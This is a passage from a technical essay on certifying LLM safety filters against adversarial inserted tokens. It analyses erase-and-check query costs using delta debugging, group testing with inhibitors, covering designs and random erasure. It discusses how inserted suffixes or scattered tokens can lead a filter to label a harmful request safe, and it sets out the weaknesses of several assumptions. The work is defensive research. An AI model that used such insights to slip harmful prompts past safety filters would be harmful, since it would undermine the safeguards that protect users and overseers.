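This drawback would probably be worse for language. MalSets treats an app as an unordered collection of features and encodes each one separately, but "film" and "ends" are harmless separately and express the request only in combination. Feeding the filter pairs of neighbouring words wouldn't help, since an attacker can break up the pair "film ends" by writing "film teapot ends". Only combinations that allow gaps survive insertion, and using those brings back the blocklist's problem with the film festival.

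### Delta debugging relies on the same assumption

Software engineers have used a form of monotonicity for decades to run fewer tests, though they know it doesn't always hold. Delta debugging shrinks an input that makes a program fail, so that a programmer can see which part causes the failure. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes its main algorithm, ddmin, which works as follows.

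1. Cut the failing input into two parts and test each one. If a part still makes the program fail, throw the rest away and start again with that part.
2. If neither does, cut the input into smaller parts. Test each part alone, and also test the input with each part removed. Whenever the failure persists, continue with the smaller input.
3. Stop when the parts are single elements and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

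In one case, ddmin reduced a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser from 896 lines to a single line in 57 tests. For an input of n elements, it takes about log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst, or from about 7 to 10,300 tests for 100 elements. An engineer who assumes monotonicity, meaning that every part of a passing input would also pass, can skip testing those parts. The worst case then grows only in proportion to n, as long as every test gives a clear result.

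Group tests often give unclear results. When Cleve and Zeller searched 8,721 changes to a debugger for the one that had broken it, most combinations of changes didn't produce a working program, and the search took 470 tests. Grouping the changes by function reduced that to 97. Prompts may behave similarly, since a prompt is often easier to read with a whole phrase missing than with the same number of scattered words missing.

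With "the program fails" replaced by "the filter labels the text harmful", ddmin would shrink a harmful prompt to a few words that the filter still labels harmful. But ddmin has to start from an input that fails, and when an attack succeeds, the filter has labelled the whole prompt safe. An engineer who applied the usual shortcut, which assumes that every part of a passing input also passes, would then skip every shortened version, including the one that reveals the attack.

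How often does the assumption fail in practice? Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, built a tool that keeps a running tally M, starting at zero. Each time a test reproduces the failure, the tool looks back at the larger inputs it has tested that contain this one. If any of them passed, monotonicity has failed and M falls by one. Otherwise M rises by one. When monotonicity suggests that a test is redundant, the tool skips it with probability

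1/(1 + e^(−M)),

which is 50% at the start and 95% at M = 3.

On 30 C programs, the tool ran 80.5% fewer tests on average than CHISEL, an established program that uses ddmin, and took 59.2% less time. In three cases it ended with a slightly larger program than CHISEL did. Tao and Xue examined one of these cases, a compiler bug, and found that the tool had wrongly skipped four tests that would have reproduced the failure. One of the four involved a larger program that didn't compile, so that program's test had no proper result. The other three were real violations of monotonicity. The larger programs ran correctly, but removing some "if" statements from them let the compiler optimise more aggressively, which exposed the bug.

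The formula measures how far confirmations outnumber violations, not how often monotonicity holds. After 90 confirmations and 80 violations, M would be 10, and the tool would skip almost every test that looked redundant, even though nearly half the observations violated the assumption. A wrong skip does little harm in delta debugging. In the compiler case, the result was 1.3% larger than CHISEL's. But a wrong skip in a search for inserted tokens could miss the attack, so a rule that skips tests based on past successes can't support a certificate.

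### Innocent words that hide harm

Clean-token monotonicity is a much weaker requirement. It requires only that if the filter flags some words of the original harmful prompt, it still flags them when more of the prompt's words are added. Most requests probably satisfy this most of the time, since extra words usually make a request clearer.

There are exceptions even for a filter that classifies every prompt correctly. Suppose the prompt "Do not hold back, tell me how the film ends" is harmful. Erasing "hold back" leaves "Do not tell me how the film ends", which is safe. Erasing "Do not" as well leaves "tell me how the film ends", which is harmful again. So adding two clean words to a harmful fragment can hide the harm even without an attacker. In tests by She and colleagues, the text that changed the verdicts was also harmless.

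Even where it holds, clean-token monotonicity doesn't let the defender skip any queries, and adding the inhibition assumption doesn't help. The extremely brittle filter described earlier, which flags only the clean prompt P, satisfies both. It satisfies monotonicity trivially because P has no further clean words to add, and it satisfies inhibition because P with any inserted token left in it is a different text, which the filter labels "safe". Yet to rule out an attack on this filter, the defender must still query every erasure set.

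### Inserted tokens as inhibitors

Inhibition helps locate the inserted tokens. If any one of them is enough to hide the harm, a harmful verdict proves that the retained set contains none, so a single query rules out every token in the set. Without inhibition, the filter might flag a text that still contains an inserted token, so a harmful verdict would not rule out any of them.

Group testing has a model for this situation. In some blood tests and drug screens, certain samples or compounds block the reaction that would reveal a positive one. In *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors*, Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2014) credit the model to Farach and colleagues. The model has three kinds of items, defective, normal and inhibitor, and a test is positive exactly when the pool contains at least one defective and no inhibitor. Suppose item 1 is defective, item 2 is an inhibitor and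 item 3 is normal. Testing item 1 alone or with item 3 gives a positive result, but testing it with item 2 gives a negative one.

Group testing with inhibitors fits prompts better than standard group testing does. A harmful verdict is the positive result, the words that carry the harm are the defectives, the inserted tokens are the inhibitors, and the remaining tokens are the normal items. As with a real filter, a negative result can occur either because the prompt contains no harmful words or because inserted tokens keep the filter from detecting them.

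The table gives the main bounds Ganesan and colleagues list for n items with at most h defectives and at most d inhibitors. Each entry shows how the number of tests grows, omitting constant factors.

| Pools | Guarantee | Items to identify | Tests sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Small-error | Defectives and inhibitors | (h + d) log n, on average |
| Non-adaptive | Zero-error | Defectives only | (h + d)² log n |
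| Non-adaptive | Zero-error | Defectives and inhibitors | (h + d)³ log n |
| Non-adaptive | Small-error | Defectives only | (h + d) log n |
| Non-adaptive | Small-error | Defectives and inhibitors | (h + d²) log n |

The bound with the cubed term applies when the exact numbers of defectives and inhibitors are known, not just upper limits. No adaptive method can use fewer than order (h + d) log n tests. When the pools are fixed in advance and the tester wants to find the inhibitors, the number of tests grows at least as the square of d, even if some chance of error is allowed.

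That square, which did not arise for small-error testing in the standard model, comes from having to show that normal items are not inhibitors. Suppose there is one defective. The only way to show that a normal item is not an inhibitor is to get a positive result from a pool that contains it, the defective, and none of the d inhibitors. If each item goes into a pool with probability p, this happens with probability p²(1 − p)^d. To avoid the inhibitors, p has to be roughly 1/d, so only about one pool in d² (up to a constant factor) gives the necessary evidence. Adaptive testing avoids the problem because, once one pool has come back positive, the tester can add other items to it and see whether the result changes.

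In this model, one defective is enough for a positive test, but harm in text usually requires several words together. Neither "film" nor "ends" alone is a request for a film's ending. Each additional word that the pool must contain multiplies the probability above by p. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (D'yachkov, Macula and colleagues, 2001) describes a model with this property. The population contains an unknown collection of sets whose members are harmful only in combination, and a test is positive when the pool contains every member of at least one set. For example, some chemicals are dangerous only when mixed. The paper treats such sets and inhibitors as separate models, whereas a prompt under attack involves both at once.

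The inhibitor model is also meant for populations that contain at least one defective. Most prompts are innocent and contain none, so the filter labels every query safe. Ganesan and colleagues' decoding rule classes an item as an inhibitor if it never appears in a positive pool, so it would class every token in an innocent prompt as inserted. The defender therefore needs a harmful verdict before trying to locate anything.

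### Tokens that hide the harm only sometimes

Full inhibition is a strong assumption that real attacks probably don't satisfy. Attackers usually optimise a string of tokens as a whole, so each fragment need not work alone. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023), which introduced erase-and-check, provides some indirect evidence. RandEC, its random variant of the method, caught more than 90% of attacked prompts while checking only 30% of the erased versions. If every surviving token hid the harm, only the few erasures that removed the whole attack string could have revealed it, and a 30% sample would often have missed them. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the attack strings may not have fooled the filter on the full prompt.

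Several models cover weaker kinds of inhibition. *Learning Immune-Defectives Graph through Group Tests* (Ganesan, Jaggi and Saligrama, 2015) studies a model in which each inhibitor blocks only some defectives, so a test is positive if the pool contains a defective without any of the inhibitors that block it. Finding out which inhibitors block which defectives takes on the order of hd log n tests in two rounds, or (h + d)² log n if the tester fixes all the pools beforehand. The paper also describes earlier work on the k-inhibitor model, where it takes at least k inhibitors to suppress a positive result, and on a design for finding sets of items that are harmful only in combination when inhibitors of unknown behaviour are also present. That last model seems to be the closest published one to the problem with prompts.

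If the k-inhibitor model held with k = 2, a single inserted token could not fool the filter. The defender could then leave one in place and catch a three-token attack by erasing every set of up to two tokens, which would take 5,051 queries for 100 tokens instead of 166,751. But an attacker who knew of this assumption would look for tokens that work alone. A certificate has to hold for the worst tokens anyone could find, so the defender needs proof that no single token fools the filter, which is itself a robustness certificate for d = 1.

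To rule out an attack, the defender can assume full inhibition as the worst case. At least one query must then erase all the inserted tokens and leave text that the filter flags. If some inserted tokens are weak, the filter flags additional versions and the procedure still rejects the prompt. The defender does need to know how much of the harmful request a query can erase along with the inserted tokens before the filter stops flagging the remaining text.

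### How many words the request can lose

One property that lets a single query stand for many is the filter's deletion tolerance. A harmful prompt has tolerance r if the filter still flags it after losing any r or fewer of its clean tokens. With a tolerance of 10, one query that erases ten tokens can replace separate queries for all 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 sets of up to three of those tokens. If all the inserted tokens are among the ten, the query removes them, and the filter still flags the prompt despite losing the clean tokens erased with them.

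This is demanding because it must hold whichever tokens are erased. "Tell me how the film ends" can probably lose "Tell", "me" or "the" and still be a request, but without "ends" it hardly is one, so its tolerance is zero. "Do not hold back, tell me how the film ends" can't have a tolerance of two if the filter classifies prompts correctly, because erasing "hold back" makes the prompt safe.

The alternative is to assume a harmful core, a set of c clean tokens that must all survive for the filter to detect the harm. In the film request, the core might be "how", "film" and "ends", so c = 3. If clean-token monotonicity also holds and the core is enough for a harmful verdict, a query can erase all the other clean tokens and still work. In a prompt of 100 tokens, three of them inserted, that leaves 94 clean tokens that the query can either erase or keep. However, the defender doesn't know where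 the core is.

A prompt with a single core has a tolerance of zero, since deleting any core token breaks the core. Repetition can raise the tolerance. For example, if a prompt asks for the ending twice, in separate sentences, and either sentence is enough for the filter, deleting one word can break only one of them, so the tolerance is at least one. In general, if clean-token monotonicity holds, r + 1 cores with no tokens in common guarantee a tolerance of at least r, because r deletions can't break all of them.

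No published study appears to have directly measured how tolerant real safety filters are of missing words, but researchers have built other text classifiers to cope with them. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes each token of a text independently with a fixed probability and combines the classifier's outputs on many such versions. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, because a long text can usually spare more words than a short one. But performance under random deletion is an average. A filter could recognise a request in 99% of randomly shortened versions and still have zero tolerance, because it fails whenever one particular word is deleted.

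Malware research has an example closer to the worst-case requirement. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) defines a property which ensures that deleting anything within any two branches of a PDF's internal structure cannot make a malicious file look benign. This is deletion tolerance for branches instead of tokens. The paper presents such properties as an alternative to full monotonicity, which reduced another detector's success on newer malware by 13%.

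Developers could train a safety filter to tolerate missing words by showing it harmful prompts with words removed, still labelled harmful. The filters in erase-and-check were instead made less likely to flag fragments, to avoid false alarms. A more tolerant filter would have to flag more fragments, including some that also appear in innocent prompts.

The defender can check deletion tolerance once, before deployment, without building any attacks, because it concerns only the filter and clean harmful prompts. For a prompt of 20 tokens, testing every deletion of up to three tokens takes 1,351 queries. For 97 clean tokens and a tolerance of 10, there are about 12.6 trillion deletions of exactly ten tokens, so the defender could test only a sample. Sampling would estimate how often deletions fool the filter, but it would not prove that none do.

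Relying on the filter's tolerance for missing words also shrinks the set of prompts that the certificate covers. Erase-and-check protects every harmful prompt that the filter flags in its original form, which was 92% of them for Llama 2. A search that erases clean tokens along with inserted ones protects only the prompts that the filter would still flag without those clean tokens. That share can't exceed 92% and could be much lower, particularly for short requests, which an attacker is free to use.

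## How many queries does a fixed design need to rule out inserted tokens?

With a deletion tolerance of r, a query that erases all the inserted tokens still reveals the harm even if it also erases up to r clean ones. The defender can therefore fix a shorter list of queries in advance, run them in parallel and still rule out every attack within the limit.

The designs below come from combinatorics. No published work appears to apply them to erase-and-check, so the query counts for prompts are derived here from the definitions.

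### Attacks in one piece

Suffixes are the simplest case. Suppose the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, with tolerance r = 4. Erasing the last four tokens catches any suffix of zero to four tokens, because it removes the whole suffix and at most four clean tokens. Erasing the last nine catches suffixes of five to nine tokens, and erasing 14, 19 and 24 covers suffixes of 10 to 20, so five queries replace the 21 needed to try every length. Erasing 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens works just as well, and because the first query is the unaltered prompt, that query usually catches an ordinary harmful request.

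In general, the defender needs (d + 1)/(r + 1) queries, rounded up. Fewer queries can't provide a guarantee if the defender knows only the filter's tolerance. A query that erases e tokens is certain to work only for suffixes of e − r to e tokens, so it covers r + 1 of the d + 1 possible lengths.

When the attacker can insert one unbroken block anywhere, the defender knows neither its length nor its position, but doesn't have to try every combination of the two. With r = 4, the defender can check for blocks of one to three tokens by erasing windows of five tokens starting at positions 1, 4, 7 and so on, with the last window moved back to fit the end of the prompt. Any such block starts at most two positions after the start of some window, so it ends inside that window. That window contains at least one inserted token, so erasing it removes at most four clean ones. Windows of eight tokens do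 the same for blocks of four to six, and so on up to windows of 23 tokens for the longest blocks.

For N = 100 and d = 20, this takes 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 = 210 windows, plus one query on the unaltered prompt, compared with 1,811 queries for the exhaustive search. If the windows start g positions apart, each window length can cover r + 2 − g block lengths, so the number of queries falls by a factor of about g(r + 2 − g). This factor is largest when g is about half of r + 2, where it is roughly (r + 2)²/4, compared with r + 1 for suffixes.

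When there are several blocks, the clean tokens erased around all of them count towards the same tolerance, r. For two blocks of up to 20 tokens each and r = 4, each window may erase only two clean tokens. The windows then start two positions apart and each window length covers two block lengths, which gives 455 windows. Testing the unaltered prompt, every window and every pair of windows takes 103,741 queries, compared with about 1.28 million for the exhaustive search. At the three milliseconds per query estimated earlier for DistilBERT, that is about five minutes instead of an hour. Each additional block leaves less tolerance for the others, and with more than r blocks, some have none.

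### Scattered tokens

When the attacker can put single tokens anywhere, windows no longer help. The defender needs a covering design, which is a list of erasure sets, each containing s positions, such that every set of d positions lies inside at least one of them.

A covering design gives a certificate for every harmful prompt P with deletion tolerance s:

1. The attacker inserts at most d tokens into P, which produces a received prompt X of N tokens.
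2. The positions of the inserted tokens lie inside some erasure set E of the design.
3. Erasing E from X removes every inserted token and at most s clean tokens. What remains is P with at most s tokens missing.
4. By the definition of tolerance, the filter labels this text harmful, and the procedure rejects X.

The proof relies on a query that contains no inserted tokens, so it requires neither inhibition nor monotonicity. It holds even if the attacker knows the entire list of queries, as with exhaustive erase-and-check.

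A tolerance of s − 1 is enough if the defender also queries the unaltered prompt. That query covers the case of no inserted tokens, and in every other case the attacker inserted at least one of the s erased tokens. The defender can't assume the attacker inserted more than one of them, because the attacker can insert fewer tokens than the limit.

A design with 14 sets can be enough for eight words. To build one, we number the words of "Tell me how the film ends teapot violet" from 0 to 7 in three-digit binary, so that "Tell" is 000 and "violet" is 111. There are seven ways to choose one or more of the three digit places. For each choice, we add the digits in those places and split the words into those with an even sum and those with an odd sum. Each split gives two sets of four words, so the seven splits give 14 sets.

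Any three words lie together in one of these sets. Any two different words fall on opposite sides in exactly four of the seven splits, so the splits separate the three pairs formed by three words 12 times in total. A split that breaks up the three words separates exactly two of the pairs. Six splits therefore break them up, and the seventh keeps them together. So 14 queries can replace the 93 that erase-and-check needs for eight tokens and d = 3.

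Three of the 14 queries erase both "teapot" and "violet". They leave "Tell me how the", "Tell me film ends" and "how the film ends". A real filter might well flag the last one, which would be enough to reject the prompt. But the certificate covers this request only if the filter still flags it after any such loss, even when all that remains is "Tell me how the", which also begins many innocent requests.

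### The smallest possible designs

Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995), in *New constructions for covering designs*, describe a bound due to Schönheim as the best general lower bound on the size of a covering design. It comes from counting in stages. Take N = 100, d = 3 and s = 20:

- Pick any two tokens. Each of the other 98 must share an erasure set with both of them, and a set that contains both has room for 18 more. At least 98/18 sets must therefore contain the pair, which rounds up to 6.
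- Pick any one token. It must appear in at least six sets with each of the other 99, and each set has room for 19 others. At least 99 × 6/19 sets must contain it, which rounds up to 32.
- All 100 tokens must appear in at least 32 sets each, and each set holds 20 tokens. The design needs at least 100 × 32/20 = 160 sets.

In one formula, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, the number of queries T satisfies

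T ≥ ⌈N/s ⌈(N − 1)/(s − 1) … ⌈(N − d + 1)/(s − d + 1)⌉ … ⌉⌉.

A lower bound doesn't show that a design of that size exists. For a figure that is certainly achievable, Gordon and colleagues cite a theorem of Erdős and Spencer, which guarantees a design with at most

C(N, d)/C(s, d) × (1 + ln C(s, d))

sets. The table compares the two bounds for a prompt of 100 tokens. Where a specific construction beats the Erdős–Spencer figure, the last column gives that instead.

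| d | Tokens erased per query, s | Exhaustive search | Fixed design needs at least | Known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 166,751 | 16,340 | about 53,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 166,751 | 1,430 | about 7,800 |
| 3 | 20 | 166,751 | 160 | 166 |
| 3 | 50 | 166,751 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.27 billion | 34,055 | about 356,000 |
| 6 | 50 | 1.27 billion | 126 | about 1,300 |
| 20 | 50 | about 7 × 10²⁰ | 14,332,522 | about 369 million |

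The 166 queries for d = 3 and s = 20 come from a geometric construction. The 125 possible triples of digits from 0 to 4 are the points of a three-dimensional space in which arithmetic wraps around at 5. Gordon and colleagues count 155 planes in this space, each with 25 points, and any three points lie on a common plane. Removing all the points of one plane leaves 100, one for each token. Of the other planes, 150 now have 20 points, and the four parallel to the removed plane still have 25.

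Each of these four needs splitting into four sets of 20, each of which leaves out a different one of four separate groups of five points on the plane. Three inserted tokens can fall in at most three of the groups, so at least one set contains all three tokens. The total is 150 + 4 × 4 = 166 queries, within 4% of the minimum. At three milliseconds each, they would take half a second, compared with eight minutes for the exhaustive search.

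For s = 50, *Coverings*, a handbook chapter by Gordon and Stinson, includes a table entry for a design with 15 sets of ten, in which any three of 20 items appear together in at least one set. Replacing each item with a group of five tokens turns it into a design for 100 tokens. It is less clear whether 14 sets would be enough. The binary-digit design has 14, but it divides the 100 tokens into eight groups, some of 12 and some of 13, so at least one set has to erase 51 tokens.

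The Schönheim bound is not always achievable. For 14 items in sets of seven with d = 3, the bound is 14 sets, and the 1995 paper listed a design of that size. The paper's *Errata* attribute that entry to a programming bug and report a later proof by Stanislaw Radziszowski that 15 sets are necessary. *New lower bounds for t-coverings* (Horsley and Singh, 2017) proves stronger lower bounds for some designs whose sets hold a large share of the items, but its basic bound doesn't raise the minimum for d = 3 with s = 20 or s = 50.

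The gap is wider when d is larger. Image classifier verification uses covering designs to choose groups of pixels, most recently in *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026). *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the best known designs for d above 3 are far from the Schönheim bound. An earlier image verifier used designs that were four times as large as the bound for d = 4 and 8.4 times as large for d = 5. The 34,055 queries for d = 6 and s = 20 are therefore probably not achievable.

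Finding a good design can be hard, but the defender has to do it only once for each prompt length. The obvious greedy method repeatedly adds whichever set covers the most uncovered combinations. The 1995 paper's version keeps a record for every possible set of s items, which means more than 10²⁰ records for sets of 20 tokens out of 100. For many sizes, the defender can instead look up a design in *Covering Designs*, an online database of the best designs its contributors have found. It includes designs for up to 100 items, with sets of up to 25 items and d up to 8. Its host, the La Jolla Combinatorics Repository, stopped accepting changes after March 1, 2026, but the data remain available.

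All these minimums are for lists whose sets contain at most s tokens. A defender who knows only that the tolerance is 19 has slightly more freedom, because a query aimed at three inserted tokens can erase 22 tokens in total. A defender who uses these larger sets also needs separate, smaller sets for attacks with one or two inserted tokens. Such a mixed list needs at least 110 queries, because sets of up to 22 tokens must still cover every group of three positions. The smallest possible list for this tolerance therefore has between 110 and 167 queries, counting the one on the unaltered prompt.

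### What the saving costs

The defender can use fewer queries only if the filter can recognise the harmful prompt with more tokens missing. The 166-query design requires it to do so with any 19 missing, and the 15-query design with any 49.

A filter that tolerates only a few missing words reduces the search only a little. One query that erases s tokens replaces C(s, d) queries that erase d tokens each. For d = 3, it replaces ten queries when s = 5 and 1,140 when s = 20. Tolerating four missing words would reduce the search by a factor of about ten at most.

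Prompt length matters much less if the number of erased tokens the filter can tolerate grows with the prompt. If a prompt of 1,000 tokens is divided into eight groups of 125, the binary-digit design covers every set of three positions with 14 queries that erase 500 tokens each. Exhaustive search would take about 167 million queries. The same 14 queries would work for a prompt of any length that divides into eight equal groups, as long as the filter could still recognise the request with half the text missing.

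A larger d remains expensive. A list of erasure sets must contain at least

C(N, d)/C(s, d) ≥ (N/s)^d

sets. If each query erases a fifth of the prompt, every additional inserted token multiplies this minimum by at least five, and if each query erases half, by at least two. For a fixed share, then, the number of queries still grows exponentially with d. At d = 20 and s = 50, even the theoretical minimum of 14.3 million queries would take about 12 hours at three milliseconds each, and the number known to be enough would take almost 13 days.

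### When a few words carry the harm

A covering design with s greater than d can't certify a request with no tolerance, such as "Tell me how the film ends". But the defender may be able to assume instead that the request has a harmful core, a set of at most c tokens such that the filter flags any selection of clean tokens that includes the whole set.

The defender doesn't know where the core or the inserted tokens are. So for every choice of c tokens and every choice of d others, the list of queries must include at least one that retains all c tokens and erases all d others. Such a list also works when the core has fewer than c tokens or the attacker inserts fewer than d, because either group can be padded with other clean tokens.

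*On Cover-Free Families* (Wei, 2023) surveys designs with this property. They are called cover-free because the queries that retain all c core tokens are never all "covered" by the queries that retain at least one of the d inserted tokens. With c = 1, this is the disjunct property from ordinary group testing. Wei traces the general version to Mitchell and Piper's 1988 work on cryptographic keys, where any c people should share a key unknown to any given group of d others.

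D'yachkov and colleagues point out two designs that always work. One erases each set of exactly d tokens, and the other keeps each set of exactly c tokens and erases the rest. For N = 100 and d = 3, the first takes 161,700 queries. The proof of erase-and-check depends on the smaller erasure sets, but this design can safely skip them because some set of three contains all the inserted tokens and avoids the core. The second design takes fewer queries when the core is very small, such as 4,950 queries on two tokens each when c = 2.

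Between these extremes, random designs do much better. Suppose c = 5, d = 3 and N = 100, and let each query retain each token with probability p. For one particular core and one particular set of three inserted tokens, a query works with probability

p⁵(1 − p)³.

This is largest at p = 5/8, where it equals about 0.503%. There are C(100, 5) × C(95, 3), or about 1.04 × 10¹³, combinations of core and inserted tokens, and T queries all miss a given combination with probability (1 − 0.00503)^T. At T = 5,946 the expected number of missed combinations falls below one, so at least one list of that length misses none. For general c and d, with p = c/(c + d), the same argument gives

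T = ln[C(N, c) × C(N − c, d)] / −ln[1 − p^c(1 − p)^d],

rounded up. Retaining exactly 63 tokens in every query, instead of 62.5 on average, reduces the total to 5,705.

This proves that a suitable list exists, but a particular random list of that length may not be suitable. Verifying one by checking all 10¹³ combinations would be a large computation, though the defender would have to do it only once. The check is less important for a longer list, since a random list of 8,686 queries has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing any combination. A valid list protects every prompt of that length for which the core assumption holds, even if the attacker has read the list. Drawing new random erasures for each prompt gives a different kind of guarantee.

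A query that retains m tokens works for C(m, 5) × C(100 − m, 3) combinations. This number is largest at m = 63, where one query covers about 0.524% of all combinations, so any list needs at least 191 queries. The minimum for this example is therefore between 191 and 5,705. Finding the smallest design of this kind is NP-complete in general, according to a theorem in Wei's survey, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

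A recursive inequality in the survey helps explain why the count rises with both c and d. For any token, the queries that retain it must form a design on the remaining tokens for c − 1 core tokens and d inserted ones, and the queries that erase it must form a design on those same tokens for c core tokens and d − 1 inserted ones. No query belongs to both groups, so the full design needs at least as many queries as the two smaller designs combined. Repeating the argument gives a minimum of C(c + d, c) queries, however short the prompt.

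For larger d, published bounds settle the growth almost completely if c stays fixed. Abdi and Bshouty (2015), in *Lower Bounds for Cover-Free Families*, improved earlier lower bounds for d above roughly the square root of N. *Lower bounds for graph reconstruction with maximal independent set queries* (2024) proves that for any fixed c the number of queries is at least of order

min{N^c, d^(c+1) log N / log d}.

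The random construction uses on the order of d^(c+1) log N queries, which is within a factor of about log d of the second term. The first term matches the number of queries used by the design that retains every set of c tokens by itself.

This growth is polynomial in d. With a core of five tokens in a prompt of 100, the random construction takes about 76,000 queries for d = 6, or four minutes at three milliseconds each, compared with 44 days for the exhaustive search. For d = 20 it takes about 17.5 million queries, which is still impractical but far below the 369 million known to be enough for a covering design that erases half the prompt. The random construction also doesn't require the filter to work when any core token is missing.

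However, the construction saves queries only when the core is small. With d = 3, it needs about 47,000 queries for a core of ten tokens and about 172,000 for a core of 15, more than it would take to erase every set of three.

The assumption also has to hold for every mixture of clean tokens a query might keep. It fails for "Do not hold back, tell me how the film ends", where erasing "hold back" reverses the meaning even though "tell me how the film ends" survives. The defender can't check every mixture, because if a prompt has 97 clean tokens, five of them in the core, there are 2⁹² ways to keep or erase the other 92.

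## What do randomly chosen erasures guarantee?

A fixed list of erasures needs a filter that can recognise a harmful request after any possible loss of clean tokens, or at least any loss outside the harmful core. If the defender instead chooses which tokens to erase at random, the filter only has to recognise the damaged request some of the time, because repeating the erasures makes a miss unlikely. The resulting guarantee has a small probability of error.

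### From one query to many

Suppose an attacker inserts at most d tokens into a harmful prompt P, and the defender erases each token of the received prompt independently with probability b. Let p(b) be the probability that the filter flags P without the inserted tokens after the same random erasure.

1. A query erases all the inserted tokens with probability at least b^d.
2. The coin tosses for the clean tokens are independent of those for the inserted ones. If the inserted tokens are all gone, the filter therefore sees P with each token erased with probability b, and flags it with probability p(b).
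3. One query therefore returns "harmful" with probability at least b^d p(b). The true figure may be higher, since the filter may also flag texts that still contain inserted tokens.
4. If the defender makes new draws for each of T queries, all of them return "safe" with probability at most (1 − b^d p(b))^T.

To bring the probability of a miss down to δ, the defender needs

T = ln(1/δ) / −ln[1 − b^d p(b)]

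queries, rounded up.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version of the bound in step 3 for sequence classifiers. It covers inserted, deleted and replaced elements, and reduces to b^d p(b) for insertions alone. *CERT-ED* contains the same inequality for text. Both methods then take a vote over the classifier's verdicts on the shortened versions, so b^d p(b) has to exceed a voting threshold. With b = 1/2, p(b) = 0.8 and a threshold of one half, even one inserted token is too many, because 0.5 × 0.8 is only 0.4. Erase-and-check rejects a prompt on the first harmful verdict, so any probability above zero is sufficient if the defender can run enough queries.

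If a fair coin toss decides whether to erase each word of "Tell me how the film ends teapot violet", both nonsense words disappear with probability 1/4. The six clean words have 64 equally likely subsets. A filter that flags exactly the subsets containing "how", "film" and "ends" flags eight of them, so p(1/2) = 1/8. Each query therefore reveals the attack with probability at least 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, and 436 queries reduce the risk of missing it to one in a million. Exhaustive search is certain to find the attack in this prompt with only 37 queries, so random erasure is a poor choice for short texts.

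It does much better on long ones, because the formula doesn't contain N. The table assumes b = 1/2, p(b) = 0.8 and a miss probability of at most one in a million. For comparison, the table also gives the number of queries known to be enough for a fixed design that erases 50 of 100 tokens each time.

| d | Chance that one query flags, at least | Random erasures | Fixed design, N = 100 | Exhaustive search, N = 100 |
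|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 132 | 15 | 166,751 |
| 6 | 1.25% | 1,099 | about 1,300 | 1.27 billion |
| 10 | 0.078% | about 17,700 | about 41,000 | about 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 0.000076% | about 18 million | about 369 million | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

At three milliseconds per query, the random search takes 0.4 seconds for d = 3, about 53 seconds for d = 10 and 15 hours for d = 20. Each additional inserted token doubles the time. Tightening the error limit from one in a million to one in a billion adds much less, raising the number of queries for d = 3 from 132 to 197.

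For d = 3, the fixed design needs far fewer queries, but its certificate requires the filter to flag the prompt after any erasure of up to 49 tokens. The random search only requires the filter to flag it after 80% of random erasures, regardless of which 20% fail. Its proof also doesn't need monotonicity, because it doesn't rely on comparing the filter's verdicts on different shortened texts.

The prompt "Do not hold back, tell me how the film ends" violated the core assumption behind the fixed designs. Suppose the filter flags every version that keeps "how", "film" and "ends", except those that keep "Do not" and lose "hold back". At b = 1/2, this exception occurs one time in 16. For d = 3, it raises the number of queries from 878 to 937.

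### How often a filter recognises a damaged request

The defender can measure p(b) for each clean harmful prompt by sampling random erasures and counting how many the filter flags. If the filter flags 825 out of 1,000, the defender can be 95% confident that p(b) is at least 0.80. Testing all 520 AdvBench prompts this way would take about 26 minutes at three milliseconds per query. Sampling could not establish deletion tolerance in the same way.

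The defender must measure p(b) separately for each prompt. If a filter always recognises 80% of the prompts after random erasure and never recognises the rest, the average is 0.8, but an attacker who uses one of the remaining prompts may succeed every time. The defender can certify the share of prompts whose own p(b) reaches the chosen level.

If a request has even one indispensable word, a query at b = 1/2 erases that word half the time, so p(1/2) can't exceed 0.5. A value of 0.8 is therefore possible only for prompts that repeat the request or express it in several ways, and the table above applies only to those prompts.

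Some classifiers do tolerate heavy erasure. *CERT-ED* reports these accuracies, each based on a vote over 1,000 randomly shortened versions of a text.

| Task | Average length in words | Share deleted | Accuracy with deletion | Accuracy of an ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 97.8% | 98.0% |

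Spam classification has only two labels, so a correct vote means the classifier was right on roughly half the versions or more. If a safety filter did as well, with p(0.9) = 0.5, the defender would need 221 queries for d = 20 instead of 18 million, because a query that erases 90% of the tokens removes all 20 inserted ones about 12% of the time.

Harmful requests are probably more like film reviews than spam. The same paper suggests that a single word, such as "not", can matter in a film review. Harmful requests also tend to be short. Kumar and colleagues put the average AdvBench prompt at about 16 tokens, so erasing 90% would leave one or two.

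Training also matters, because methods of this kind generally work poorly with a classifier that has seen only complete inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore train theirs on randomly shortened ones. Erase-and-check's DistilBERT filter was not trained on randomly shortened harmful prompts, which probably lowers its p(b).

Heavy erasure is easier with longer texts. In malware detection, where a file can contain hundreds of thousands of bytes, Huang and colleagues deleted 99.5% of the bytes and still classified 96.5% of files correctly, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary detector. They certified 91% of files against any 128 edits to their bytes, using about a thousand queries per file. They estimate that a brute-force check would take more than 10^308 queries.

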